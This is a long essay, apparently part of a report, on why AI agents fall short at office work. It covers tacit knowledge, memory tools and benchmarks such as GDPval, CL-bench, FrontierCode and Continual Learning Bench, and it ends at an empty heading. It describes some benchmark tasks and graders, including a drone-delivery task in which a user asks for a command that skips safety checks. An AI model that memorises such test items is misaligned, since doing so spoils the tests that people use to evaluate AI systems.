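To test whether a model misuses information, a tester has to make sure the model had it. *Sufficient Context* (2024) did this for systems that fetch documents before answering, by separating the questions that the fetched text was enough to answer from those that it wasn't. The larger models of the time did well when the text was enough, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. An agent can also make the reverse mistake and claim that information is missing when it is in the context window, which *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts as a "context miss".

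*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models all the information they needed to solve 1,899 tasks about things they could not have learned about in training, such as the laws of an invented country. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without that information, the success rate was below 1%, so the models did use what they read, but not well enough. These results are from early 2026, and newer models probably do better. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the tasks' requirements to the task or the supplied material. Twelve existing methods for improving how models handle context brought only limited gains.

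Bookkeeping is closer to an ordinary job. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 160 expert-written tasks set in ten invented companies, with all the necessary files available. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. The researchers sorted 74 failures by the three best models and attributed 59% to 79% of each model's failures to reasoning. Typically the model found the right documents and then applied the wrong rule. For example, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. These shares are weak evidence about the average job, because the researchers chose tasks that earlier models had done badly and left out any that required asking a person. But they do show that access to the right files is not enough for work this difficult.

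Supplying every document can cause mistakes. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that fetching more text made the right passage more likely to be in the context window, but answers were best with a moderate amount of text and got worse beyond that. If the agent still subtracts the kettles after receiving the whole archive, the company should try again with two pages before blaming the model.

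### Corrections

Testing whether a correction lasts takes two sessions. The director corrects the agent in February, and in March the company runs the report twice, once as usual and once with the correction pasted in. If only the second report is right, the agent can use the correction but didn't receive it in the usual run, which is usually a problem with the harness. In *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants over many sessions, some agents treated a request as self-contained even though earlier sessions had established what it required. If the agents had access to those sessions, more storage wouldn't help, because they failed to check them.

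Testing whether an agent can generalise requires new cases, including some that look similar but where the lesson doesn't apply. An agent that has learned how to treat a recalled kettle should treat a recalled toaster the same way, but not a kettle that a customer returned because it was the wrong colour. If it leaves both the toaster and the wrong-coloured kettle out of its deductions, it has only learned to ignore returns. Early-2026 models seem to have been weak at this kind of generalising. In *CL-bench*, they did worst on tasks that involved working out laws from data or reasoning inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of them on average.

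### A monthly report in invented numbers

Suppose the company scores many such reports. The figures here are invented. The agent writes an acceptable report 40% of the time. This rises to 70% when it has every relevant document, and to 72% when it also gets ten rounds of feedback. A new employee starts at 50% and reaches 90%.

The agent's first attempts score 50 points lower than the experienced employee's work. Giving the agent documents closes 30 points of that gap, giving it feedback closes another 2, and 18 remain. The 2 points from feedback are the agent's gain, which is its score with the earlier experience minus its score without it.

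The employee improved by 40 points and the agent by 2, but part of the employee's gain came from reading the documents and asking colleagues where things are. A fair comparison would use an employee who gets all the documents on the first day. If that employee started at 75% and reached 90%, practice would have added 15 points for the employee and 2 for the agent.

The 18 remaining points could be due to unrecorded information, bad reasoning or a failure to learn. To separate these causes, the company can interview the experienced employee and give the agent a written record of the answers. If the agent then reaches 84%, 12 of the points were due to information that nobody had recorded. A manager could fairly call that an integration problem. Someone who shares Patel's view could reply that the employee picked up the same information without an interview, and that the agent lacks this ability.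 Both would be right, so it helps to report the 12 points separately. The other 6 are due to either a capability deficit or knowledge that the employee couldn't put into words.

The split between documents and feedback also depends on which comes first. If the company had started with feedback, the agent might have gone from 40% to 60%, because the director's corrections contained many of the same facts as the documents.

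| | Without the documents | With the documents |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 40% | 70% |
| Ten rounds of feedback | 60% | 72% |

In this order, feedback adds 20 points and the documents add only 12, for the same total of 32. Some of the gain could come from either one, and it is counted toward whichever the company tries first. One can also depend on the other. If the director keeps telling the agent to use the new price list but the agent doesn't have it, the feedback adds nothing until the documents arrive.

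Averaging the two orders gives the documents 21 points and feedback 11, but managers don't need these averages. They need to know how much feedback would add at their own company, which is 2 points if it has already supplied the documents and 20 if it has nothing written down. It's best to test all four combinations, with and without documents and feedback. This is easier with an agent than with a person, since the company can start the same agent afresh for each test, while an employee can't unlearn the job.

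A gain of 2 points would also be hard to detect. With 100 reports in each condition, the standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.72 × 0.28/100), or about 6 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 4,000 reports in each condition, but a monthly report provides only 12 cases a year. A company that says its agent does or doesn't learn from feedback is often basing this on a handful of cases.

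### What an office can write down

How much documents can help depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a machine that isn't fully used, surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and a shipper who earns a living by using space on half-empty steamers. He also mentions how much of their working lives people spend learning particular jobs after finishing their training.

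This knowledge is easy to put into words, such as "there are 400 spare kettles in the warehouse". But it is scattered among many people, it goes out of date quickly, and statistics lose it by lumping together things whose differences matter. Hayek wanted to leave decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot" and send him whatever else he needed to know. An agent is on the spot only if it has a live connection to the stock system and the messages about it, which will often help more than an excellent handbook. This is an integration problem that the company has to keep solving.

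The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. In an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi says that what medical students read about symptoms is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. He thought that instructions always leave a gap, and that pupils who bridge it have discovered something the teacher couldn't tell them. The director's remark about kettles leaves a gap of this kind, and the toasters show whether the agent has bridged it.

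A machine may still be able to learn what nobody can explain to it. Computers learned to recognise faces from examples, without a description of how people do it, and language models learned grammar and style in much the same way. An agent with ten years of approved reports might therefore learn a preference that the director could never explain, but it probably couldn't learn that preference from one raised eyebrow in a meeting.

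The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it stays unspoken because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins thinks people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but not collective knowledge, as far as anyone can foresee. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins doubts that it can judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

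Collins's best-known case shows that copying can succeed where written instructions fail. In the 1970s he visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that nobody managed it from written sources alone. Those who copied a working laser also copied its short electrical lead, sometimes without knowing that the length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this is hardly knowledge if nobody knew it. Copying is useful to an employer either way. An old report template may also work for reasons nobody has noticed, and an agent that starts from a copy of it will get the benefit.

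Office jobs need very little somatic knowledge but a great deal of relational knowledge. The deal over the kettles is a typical example, since it probably never occurred to the director that anyone might not know about it. Of the six areas that Chao and colleagues found newcomers learning, the organisation's people, language and history seem mostly relational. Its politics and values are more collective, and include how bad a month has to be before somebody should warn the chairman in person. Collins points out that the three kinds usually occur together, so one can't sort a job's tasks among them. Nobody seems to have measured the proportions. IDC's *The knowledge your AI may never have* (2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at a market-research company, blames tacit knowledge for many disappointing AI projects, but leaves open whether such knowledge makes up 25%, 60% or 90% of what an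 organisation knows.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that models miss much of what experts know because experts build it up in conversation. Their example is a group of gravitational-wave physicists who explained why they would ignore a professional-looking paper from the fringe of their field. Some of their reasons are easy to look up, such as the author's thin record. Others are the paper's style and the fact that they had never heard of the journal. Not having heard of a journal is useful evidence only to someone who has spent years hearing about the right ones, and a model that has read nearly everything can't use it in the same way. Many office conversations, by contrast, now leave a recording or a chat log, so a model could read some of them if given permission.

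### The temp and the memory tool

Suppose an expert accountant temps at the wholesaler every day, remembers nothing of earlier days, and relies on a handover file. If the temp subtracts the kettles because the file doesn't mention the recall, the mistake comes from that omission. But the temp wrote yesterday's entry and may have judged poorly what to include.

The company can test whether the temp only lacks information by providing a file written by someone who has done the job for years. If the temp then works as well as that employee, better notes were all the temp needed. If the work is still worse, either the temp is missing something that can't be written in a file, or reading the file takes up too much of the working day. This kind of shortfall is a capability deficit, though not a lack of intelligence, because the temp can't retain the months of experience that the job offers everyone.

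The memory tool is a harder case. Suppose the agent has wrongly subtracted recalled goods every month since January, the company installs a tool that stores corrections, and the mistake never happens again. The model itself is the same as before. It could always apply the correction when it had it, and it still can't keep the correction by itself, but the system of model, harness, tools and stored notes now can. So the mistake was an integration problem, and calling the model incapable would be a bit like saying that an accountant who needs a spreadsheet can't do accounts. Patel and Amodei disagree partly because Patel was mostly talking about what a model can learn, while Amodei's best example, Claude Code reading a codebase, is a system.

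Every score measures a model together with its harness and settings, even when a league table lists only the model. Benchek and colleagues ran eight models in two harnesses and found that switching harness added 1.2 points on average, but it added 7.5 points for Grok 4.5 and took 0.8 from Claude Fable 5. Neither harness let the agent learn from earlier tasks, so this result isn't evidence about memory tools. The spending limit mattered far more for some models. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50, so a company that had set the lower limit would have thought the model was bad. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, also depend on the harness. A claim that a model can't do something therefore means that nobody has yet got it to do so with a reasonable set-up, and a better harness can disprove the claim without any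 change to the model.

A memory tool can also make an agent seem to have learned when a person did the learning, for example if an engineer noticed the mistake and typed in a rule about recalled goods. To check whether the agent can learn without the engineer's help, the company could move it and its tool to a different report, keep the engineer out of the work, and see whether the agent's mistakes become rarer there too.

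## What benchmarks supply that jobs do not

If the models are to blame for poor results at work, their high scores on benchmarks need explaining. The usual explanation is that a benchmark task includes everything the model needs, so the score doesn't measure how badly the model would do without it. Researchers can test this by removing some of what the task provides and measuring how far the score falls. They can also supply every relevant fact and check whether the model still fails.

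### What comes with a task

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from OpenAI that resembles office work more closely than most. Professionals in 44 occupations, averaging 14 years of experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The model receives a request, usually with files, and produces something like a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other professionals then compare the result with a human expert's version, with neither labelled. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons, and models have improved a great deal since.

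The request in a GDPval task contains the full context. In a job, the worker often has to find that out by asking what the report is for and what was wrong with the last one. GDPval also supplies the right files, whereas an accountant at a real company might first have to choose between three versions of a price list on a shared drive. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Much of what a newcomer has to learn about an employer therefore can't affect the score.

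The goal also stays fixed, whereas a client may change its mind partway through a job. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, list similar simplifications in the tasks they use at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In these tasks, the environment changes little unless the agent changes it, the agent has nobody to coordinate with, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result.

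A benchmark also comes with a grader, which relieves the user of checking the work. GDPval shows how much this matters. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's version is worse than a human's. The expected time per task is then

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time an expert needs to do the task, and w the share of attempts that beat the human version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which made it 90 times as fast as the expert. With w at 39%, the formula gives about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. Better models have raised w since then, but R falls only when the expert trusts the worker enough to check less, and that trust usually comes from having worked together.

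Finally, each task is independent of the ones before it. The model doesn't have to deal with the consequences of a mistake it made last month, but it also doesn't benefit from having already written forty reports for the same client.

### Shorter instructions

Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on shortened versions of the GDPval prompts. The new prompts averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how the finished document should look. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work on these prompts lower than its work on the full ones, and the model had particular trouble working out the context.

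So full briefs do improve a model's results, or at least they improved GPT-5's. But the short prompts removed different kinds of help at once. GPT-5 could have found the data by searching the files, so failing to do so is the model's fault. Nobody could have deduced an unstated formatting preference, so a person would have lost points there too. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't give the short prompts to professionals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bad brief lowers a model's score more than a professional's.

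They also gave GPT-5 a page of general advice to check its work carefully, and to turn its documents into images and look at them before handing them in. The share of runs in which it inspected its own output rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The advice contained nothing about any particular employer. An employer who had seen the black squares might reasonably have concluded that GPT-5 couldn't make a decent PDF, but one page of instructions was enough to fix the problem. If an integration problem is one that better information fixes, this was an integration problem, though a developer could solve it for every customer at once by training the model to look at its own work.

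### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues measure AI in units of human working time. They time skilled people on software tasks, and then find the length of task that a model completes half the time, which they call its time horizon. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero, so the model has an even chance when t equals h. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons have grown enormously since then, but the question of whose time to use for t remains.

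METR's contractors know the field but lack organisational context. A program's maintainer, by contrast, remembers its past bugs and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's internal code repositories and split one issue in two. They compared how long the repository's maintainers and outside contractors took on four of the resulting tasks. Maintainers also scored the results, from 0 for work that needed fundamental changes to 1 for work they could use as it was. Three models from 2024 tried the same issues several times each.

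| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash when saving a chart | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| Add a missing reweighting step to the statistics | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the split issue (the contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 1 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0.02 |

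The maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors. The comments were the simplest job for the maintainers, yet no model completed it in about 30 attempts. The models did roughly as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, and much worse than one would expect from the maintainers' times. But the contractors and the models struggled with different things. Contractors often had to look up a tool or a statistical method, whereas the models knew the tools but got lost in the larger codebase.

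Competent people differ so much in speed that "human time" isn't a single unit. Suppose maintainers do every task r times as fast as contractors. If METR used the maintainers' times instead, each t would shrink to t/r, and the formula would fit the same successes and failures with a horizon of h/r. A model with an 18-hour horizon in contractors' time would have a horizon of between 1 and 3.6 hours in maintainers' time. The 18-hour figure compares the model with skilled people new to the work, so a manager who reads it as 18 hours of the company's own staff time will expect too much of the model, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate.

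On the four tasks, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple of the maintainers' time. If so, the delay would hardly matter on a job lasting several days. Four tasks are too few to settle this, and Kwa and colleagues note that new junior engineers often take weeks to become useful, which suggests a much longer delay at some companies. It also matters how often the delay recurs. A contractor who stays on gets to know the code once, while a stateless agent has to do so again for every task. The agent reads much faster, though, so the delay may be short if reading the code is all it takes.

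*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks. It found that how long a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, apart from an irregularity between 2 and 30 minutes. This supports using human time to measure the difficulty of tasks that need little context, but it doesn't show how to convert a time horizon into the time an experienced employee would need.

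Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but had been improving at a similar rate on both. Tidy benchmarks may therefore overstate what models can do in an office without overstating how quickly models are improving.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

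Programmers who want to change a shared project submit a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. A benchmark usually replaces the maintainer with automatic tests. In 2025, METR compared test results with reviewers' judgements on 18 tasks with a single model, using its own staff as the reviewers. It then ran a larger study with real maintainers.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three well-known projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they would in real life. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and addressed issues in SWE-bench Verified, then a standard coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests.

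Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 pull requests that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance scored 50%. After this correction, scores based on maintainers' decisions were still about 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests. If maintainers reject nearly a third of the work that their own projects accepted, some of the unwritten standard differs from one reviewer to the next, and even an attentive newcomer couldn't satisfy every reviewer.

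Missing context can explain some of the rejections, where the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, since a model can't know a project's unwritten habits. But the maintainers also rejected pull requests that broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many of the failures were functional errors of this kind. Knowing the maintainers' taste wouldn't have prevented those errors. The benchmark's tests missed them as well as the breaches of convention.

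METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a pull request after getting comments, and METR thinks better prompts would probably fix many of the problems. Still, even with the same information, GPT-5 was much worse at code quality than Anthropic's models, and the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. The result makes it a little less surprising that developers in METR's early-2025 trial worked more slowly with AI on their own projects.

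### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on what maintainers will accept. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe working with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them refuse a solution. The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. The agent also receives the project's written guidelines on testing and style, and is supposed to work out the rest as a human contributor would. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many criteria it meets overall, with some counting more than others.

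In one task, the agent must write a new function that prints warnings and use it wherever the program issues one. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. Users would see the same text, but if somebody later changed where the new function sends its output, the first line of each of these warnings would go to one place and the rest to another. An experienced programmer could have spotted this problem on their first day on the project, so it is hard to blame on missing organisational context. One more sentence in the instructions would probably have prevented it, but only by supplying reasoning the model should have done itself.

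Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more essential criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
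|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Models that scored fairly close together on the earlier version are far apart on this one. Unstated requirements may have widened the gap, but Cognition also made the tasks bigger and the standards stricter, so one can't attribute the whole increase to unstated requirements.

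In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 49.1% for the model of that name, the highest in its comparison. A solution that meets every essential criterion can still lose points for style, so the share of solutions that meet them all must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would refuse 50.9% of the model's work.

The previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. The 17-point improvement most likely came from Anthropic training a model that infers more from the context it has. The benchmark gives every model the same instructions and code, and the new model had not spent six months working with the maintainers. This supports Greenblatt's suspicion that much of what looked like missing experience in 2025 was a lack of ability, at least in programming.

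Programming for an open-source project is a favourable case, however, because the code is public, the project has written guidelines, and Cognition's thoroughness criteria cover only what an agent could be expected to infer. A company's unwritten rules may have left no trace in any file. Even the most thorough model can't infer that the finance director hates a certain supplier from a spreadsheet that doesn't mention it.

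### When everything is in the window

If missing information were the whole problem, models should do very well once they have it. But on CL-bench, where Dou and colleagues supplied everything the models needed, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and even the best, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7%. (Continual Learning Bench, despite the similar name, measures improvement across a series of related tasks.)

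These low rates are partly a result of strict scoring. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and a model has to meet all of them to solve the task. If the criteria were independent and equally difficult, a model that met 91.7% of them would solve about 24% of the tasks (0.917^16.6). Real criteria are neither, and a model that misunderstands a rule will fail several at once, so a model that solves 23.7% of the tasks could be meeting far fewer than 91.7% of the criteria. But its other answers aren't necessarily worthless. Whether the strict rule is fair depends on the job. A manager who notices one wrong figure in a memo can correct it in a minute.

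In one task that Gemini 3 Pro failed, it had the manual for an invented drone-delivery system, and a user demanded an urgent delivery of hazardous goods with a command that skips the safety checks. The model correctly refused to use the command, because the manual contains no such command. It then wrote an alternative that left out the airspace request the manual requires and didn't fill in which drone to use or where to send it, though the user's message gave both details. The response met two of the task's four criteria.

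Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored some of the material in 55.3% of its failures and misused some of it in 61.5%, with many answers doing both. The weakest models ignored material in about 66% of their failures, but strong and weak models misused it at about the same rate. Better models seem to notice more of the material without being much better at applying it. Some answers even claimed that there wasn't enough information. More thinking raised GPT-5.1's solving rate only a little, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

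All the models solved fewer tasks as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate fell by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest. This is a problem for a company that plans to supply missing context by giving the model all the material it has.

The form of the knowledge also mattered. When the material set out legal rules much as a manual does, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. The models did much worse at advising on legal disputes, where they had to weigh evidence and decide which principles applied. A company might likewise find that models are better at applying its expenses policy than at judging when to make an exception.

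Unwritten requirements explain very few of the failures on CL-bench. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* traced 71.6% of the requirements to explicit statements in the task or the material and another 21.1% to patterns for checking an answer. Only 0.4% were impossible to derive. The failures are therefore mostly capability deficits, because the models had what they needed and didn't use it properly. For the same reason, CL-bench barely tests how well a model picks up unwritten customs.

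GPT-5.1 is now several generations old, and later models have probably improved on its 23.7%, although GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. Even a model that solved twice as many tasks would still fail more than half of them with every necessary fact in its context window. Models also fall well short on more recent tests that supply all the files, such as the accounting test by Benchek and colleagues.

The claim is therefore correct that benchmark scores hide a deficit, but it only partly explains the deficit. A model given a full brief looks more useful than it will be to an employer who can't write one, and the contractors show that outside experts are at a similar disadvantage. But models also fail when the brief is complete, so some of the shortfall is visible on benchmarks and isn't due to the employer. The experiments don't give a general figure for how much of the shortfall comes from each source,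 because each uses different tasks and none compares a model with an experienced employee under all the same conditions.

Benchmarks provide even less evidence about learning on the job. An agent's FrontierCode score would be the same whether it could learn a great deal or nothing from fifty pull requests to the same project.

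## Tests of improvement across related work tasks

To find out whether an agent learns from its work, researchers have to give it a series of related tasks and check whether doing the early ones helps with the later ones. Several groups built such tests in 2026. They are directly relevant to Patel's claim that models don't get better with practice, although none takes place at a real company.

### Gain

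A high total score on such a series doesn't show that a system learned anything. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who leads one of the projects, explains this with two imaginary systems in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). One does well on every task but never improves, while the other starts out much weaker and gets better as it goes. The first system has the higher total even though only the second is learning. A score that rises over the series isn't proof of learning either, because the later tasks may just be easier.

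Asawa's solution is to run every system through the series twice. In the stateful run, the system keeps whatever it has built up, such as the conversation so far or a file of notes. In the stateless run, the testers wipe all of this after each task. The gain on task t is the difference between the two scores:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

The difficulty of the task and the model's general ability affect both scores, so the difference between them mostly reflects the effect of the earlier tasks. A negative difference means that experience made the system worse.

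Different kinds of work have different scoring scales, and a system that already does well has less room to improve. Normalised gain therefore divides the improvement by the room that was available:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

Suppose an agent averages 0.40 when it starts every task afresh and 0.55 when it keeps its experience, and the maximum is 1. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, which is a normalised gain of 25%. Education researchers had already used this measure to compare physics courses. An agent that went from 0.90 to 0.925 would have the same normalised gain, so readers need to see the score as well.

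### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 301 tasks in six new series. The tasks in each series share some structure that the agent doesn't know at first and can discover only by working on them. Problems from existing benchmarks were unsuitable because solving one mathematics competition problem, for example, hardly helps with the next. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that practice ought to help.

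In one series, the agent fixes 19 bugs in two open-source programs. In another, it plays 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed weaknesses, such as one who never folds. It also forecasts furniture sales, maps radio transmitters that can go silent for long periods, and estimates survival rates for an invented disease from five studies, each biased in a different way.

The remaining series is loosely based on the work of a data engineer, who on the first day faces a mass of unfamiliar tables and needs a long time to answer any question. The agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic and the conventions inconsistent. Prices are in whole cents for electronics, for example, but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores

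r = 1 − q/15

where q is the number of queries, and a wrong answer scores nothing. An agent that remembers which table holds the electronics reviews and which column marks verified purchases can count those purchases with a single query, for a score of 0.93. An agent without that knowledge has to spend a few queries looking around first.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics get a new price column, but the old one stays, so old queries still run and return outdated prices. A table of product attributes becomes a "legacy" copy with some rows missing. The testers tell the agent about the migration, and it has to work out which of its beliefs are now wrong. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this series, averaging 0.55 with its experience and 0.21 without, a normalised gain of 44%.

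Averaged across all six series, the best of the twelve systems was Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, at 25.4%. The others included dedicated memory systems: a notepad that the model rewrites as it works; Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones; and ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons. ACE, running on GPT-5.4, cost $62.80 for a full run, about twice as much as the best system, and gained only 8.6%.

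But some of these differences are too small to support a ranking. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 reached 23.9%, well within the margin of error. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and keeping the whole history gained 20.1%. The figures differ slightly on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where Claude Code is level with the best system and Mem0 is somewhat ahead of keeping the whole history with GPT-5.4. Keeping the whole history also has an advantage in a series this short, because most of the history fits in the context window.

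Results differ greatly between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The following normalised gains for Sonnet 4.6, with three ways of keeping its experience, are calculated from the totals that Asawa and colleagues report for each series.

| Series | Tasks | Whole history | Notepad | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 12 | 71% | 75% | 65% |
| Database | 40 | 25% | 11% | 44% |
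| Radio transmitters | 90 | 24% | 23% | 35% |
| Bug fixes | 19 | 23% | 8% | 6% |
| Medical studies | 20 | 7% | 16% | −13% |
| Poker | 120 | 3% | −25% | 7% |
| Average | | 25.4% | 18.2% | 23.9% |

Furniture sales account for nearly half of the best system's average, which would be 16% without them. They are also the weakest evidence of learning. Each year the agent receives only one shop's sales for the past year. A stateful agent keeps its working folder, so it accumulates several years of data from all three shops, while a stateless agent has to forecast from one year at one shop. Much of the gain could therefore come from having more data, and a company could provide the same benefit by giving a stateless agent the old spreadsheets.

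Notes can hurt performance a lot. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won an average of 2.6 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand without any experience, but about 1.0 with its notepad. In the medical series, the notepad system had the highest gain of any system but also the lowest score. Its estimates improved from very bad to bad, and in both runs it would have done better by giving every group of patients the study's overall survival rate.

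All twelve systems had a positive average gain, so models do improve with practice, at least in this limited sense. Patel accepts that models learn within a session, and a system that keeps 40 questions and answers in its context window is in effect working in one very long session. He doubts that the improvement can last and build up over months, and these series are too short to test that.

A more capable model didn't necessarily learn more. Claude Opus 4.7, the larger and more expensive of the two Claude models, gained less with its whole history (19.5%) than Sonnet 4.6 did, though the margins of error overlap. Asawa and colleagues intended the benchmark to work this way, since a stronger model that learns no better should have a higher stateless score as well as a higher stateful one.

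### Stability and plasticity

Learning at work involves both keeping old knowledge and replacing it when it is out of date. Researchers call the ability to retain and reuse earlier knowledge "stability" and the ability to take in new information "plasticity". The two are in some tension, because a system that revises its beliefs easily can also lose ones it should have kept.

Asawa and colleagues divided each system's gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change in the work, when the agent has only its older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, when the agent has seen something of the new situation. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well than Claude Code and systems that kept their whole history. GPT-5.4 with its whole history had almost no stability, which suggests that it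 gained mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions. However, the evidence on stability is thin because changes are rare, with the database changing only once in 40 questions.

Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa suspects that written notes can make this worse, since a model may be confident in what it has already recorded and slow to edit it, but he considers the question open. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also found that stale memory harmed an agent that keeps all its knowledge in a folder of scripts and notes.

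Agents can also reverse their conclusions too easily. In the sales series, one agent scored 0.945 and decided it had predicted too many king-size beds for New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. It then scored 0.936 and decided it had predicted too few, so it forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 beds by 2040. Both scores were high and almost the same, so a sensible analyst would have adjusted the forecast slightly, if at all.

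In the fifteenth study of the medical series, an agent found that the measurements it needed were missing for 28 of the 36 groups of patients. Earlier studies had included those measurements, and the agent had relevant material in its notes. But it decided that the 28 groups belonged to some other set of studies and gave them all the same estimate. Asawa and colleagues class this capability deficit as a failure of plasticity, although it looks at least as much like a failure of stability, since the agent didn't reuse what it already had.

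### Newer models

Asawa and colleagues tested systems that used models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and the public leaderboard had added no others by the end of the year. The most relevant newer result is from June, when Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play the card game *Slay the Spire* with and without a persistent file of notes. The notes improved its performance three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

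This comparison of gains suggests that newer models make better use of their own notes. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the scores behind the ratio, so a gain three times as large could still be small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model lists examples of the model falling short of human researchers. In one, it risked disrupting a meeting without first checking its memory, which contained a solution.

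### The Continual Learning Exam

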